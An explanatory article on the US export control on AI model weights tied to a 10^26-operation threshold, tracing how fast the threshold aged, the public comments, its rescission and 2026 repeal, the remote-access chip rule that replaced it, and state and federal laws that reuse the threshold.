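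### How quickly a fixed number ages

If the operations used in the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, the time they take to grow tenfold is

log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

If the frontier grew fivefold a year, a threshold set exactly at the frontier in January 2025 would have been a tenth of the frontier by June 2026. To keep it at the frontier, BIS would have had to double it about every five months, or multiply it by five at each annual review. With growth of four to six times a year, the range that Epoch AI considers plausible, the frontier would grow tenfold in 15 to 20 months. At the 2.8 times a year implied by BIS's chip schedule, that would take about 27 months.

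The largest known training run has grown more slowly than that. In 2026 it was still Grok 4, and the threshold was about a fifth of its size, much as it had been for Grok 3 in February 2025. The threshold became outdated mostly because more companies could reach it and because developers learned to do more with fewer operations.

BIS's reasons favored raising the threshold, which would keep the control on the newest models as training runs grew. Keeping the control on a fixed level of danger would instead mean lowering the threshold, because better algorithms let ever smaller training runs reach the same level of ability.

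### The comments

BIS asked for comments by 15 May 2025. Its docket lists 67 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), about a fifth of the 332 that NTIA received on open-weight models the year before.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the first license requirement for model weights would be a starting point for more. The chip controls were a good precedent for this warning, since BIS had extended them from China to the whole world in little over two years. In the diffusion rule, BIS called its new limits on large clusters "a logical extension" of the earlier controls. BIS could easily have extended the control on weights in the same way, by lowering the threshold, adding open models or removing the exception for companies from the listed allies.

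Most of the public argument was about chips. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to drop the limits on how many chips companies could send to countries outside the listed allies, but to keep the security standards. Anthropic supported the rule but wanted to lower the number of chips that a buyer in those countries could import without a license, because it thought that about 1,700 H100s per buyer would make smuggling too easy.

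Neither company's main concern was the 10^26 threshold. This is unsurprising, since only a few developers were near it in early 2025, and most of those could have used License Exception AIA. The companies with the most reason to object to the weight control were based outside the listed allies, and they were either years away from training such a model or could avoid the control by publishing the weights.

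BIS could have answered the comments in a final rule, but it announced the rescission two days before the comment period closed. The government's list of planned regulations soon listed the same rulemaking as "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion".

### From announcement to repeal

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, which had supported the 10^26 figure and told the Commerce Department to update the order's technical conditions regularly. The diffusion rule survived because BIS had issued it under the Export Control Reform Act, but the government no longer had a standing instruction to revisit the number.

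On 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. BIS also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. These complaints concerned the whole framework, above all its ranking of countries. BIS gave no separate reason for abandoning the control on weights and did not dispute the evidence for the 10^26 threshold.

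The announcement did not change the regulation. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress, whether the Commerce Department should have submitted the announcement to Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send Congress every new rule before it takes effect, so that Congress can vote to reject it. GAO's decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), examined what the announcement had done.

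The department argued that it had only begun rescinding the rule and was using its ordinary discretion over enforcement in the meantime. In its decision of 12 May 2026, GAO accepted the first point because the planned rescission was not yet final and the diffusion rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO rejected the second because the department had told its staff not to enforce the rule against anyone, which in practice suspended the license requirements for chips and weights. GAO concluded that this instruction was itself a rule and that the department should have submitted it.

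The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking whether the rule applied to them, because the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. A future administration could in principle have pursued exports made while BIS was not enforcing the rule. A company could point to a public promise not to enforce, so the risk was probably small, but a lawyer could not tell a client to ignore the risk.

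The rule's storage conditions for weights formally became binding on 15 January 2026, eight months after BIS had said it would not enforce them. On 7 August 2026, eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still included the exception for weights under ECCN 4E091. BIS had last amended that text the day after it published the rule.

BIS had tried to replace the rule earlier that year. It sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The official description of that project mentioned rescinding only "portions" of the diffusion rule, so BIS may have considered keeping some control on weights. In August, Miller & Chevalier told clients to expect the formal rescission by the end of the government's fiscal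 year in September (*BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026), but BIS missed that date too.

BIS repealed the control on weights in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule published on 19 November 2026 with immediate effect. The rule removed ECCN 4E091, the foreign direct product rule for weights, License Exception AIA and the authorization for data centers that had passed a security review, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The control on weights had been in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS wrote in the new rule that it "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

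### What BIS controls instead

The new rule returns to controlling chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its purpose is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS also added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

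Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s. At the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, that many chips would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and would need about 12 years to reach 10^26, the old threshold for weights. BIS now restricts a Chinese company's access to computing power even at a smaller scale than DeepSeek used for V3, but it no longer has a list entry for the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations.

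An American developer can therefore give a copy of its best closed model to a university in Brazil without needing a license under the control list. Unpublished American weights are still subject to the EAR, so embargoes and the restrictions on dangerous users and uses still apply. If an Indian company trains a closed model in India on American-designed chips, the use of those chips no longer brings the model under American jurisdiction.

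The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises doubts about BIS's authority to issue the new rule. BIS had long advised cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. WilmerHale notes that BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and takes this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government.

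Controlling weights raised fewer doubts of this kind, because copying a file to another country fits the existing definition of an export, while using a model through an API does not. If courts accept that BIS may restrict the remote use of chips, a later administration could try the same argument to restrict remote use of the strongest models, which BIS chose not to control in 2025.

BIS is taking comments on the rule for 60 days, until mid-January 2027, so parts of it may change.

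### Other laws that use 10^26

The 10^26 threshold outlasted both the executive order and the diffusion rule. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and follow it.

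California used the threshold to require disclosure and plans, whereas BIS used it to require permission for exports. California's law also covers open-weight models, which BIS exempted. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, including copies that never leave the United States, which BIS's storage conditions did not cover. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that trains models of this size.

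SB 53 also sets a date for reconsidering its threshold, which ECCN 4E091 did not. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider, among other things, whether developers could tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders could verify it. The legislature would still have to pass any change.

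New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. The act also covered models distilled from a covered model at a cost of more than $5 million. This rule was simpler than BIS's ten percent test and addressed the same problem, that a small model can gain a large one's abilities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

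Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the same number in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing them, and hand over information that could include the weights. The bill would use the operation count to decide which models to test, as Heim and Koessler had recommended, but a developer that refused to take part could not release its model.

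The European Union kept its lower threshold of 10^25 operations but let the Commission change it by delegated act, a rule that the Commission adopts and the European Parliament or the member states can block. This gives European officials a defined procedure for the kind of revision that BIS left open.

### Controlling weights without a threshold

Some proposals set no compute threshold. Two weeks after BIS published the diffusion rule, Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would have banned all exports of AI technology to China. A ban that broad would also have raised the problem BIS avoided by exempting published weights, since developers cannot keep weights out of China once they publish them.

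In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted more narrowly, sending Anthropic a letter that required a license for its Mythos and Fable models. When officials name a company and its models, they do not have to choose a number of operations or a set of benchmarks, and they can act as soon as they know what a model can do. But they can also single out one developer and spare its competitors. Other companies cannot tell beforehand whether they will be next, whereas with a published threshold, even a poorly chosen one, they could check whether their models were covered.

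The letter is also relevant to Cato's warning. BIS repealed the first license requirement for weights before it grew into a larger system. But the government had accepted in January 2025 that exporting a commercial model's weights could require a license, and a year and a half later an administration that had denounced the diffusion rule required one.
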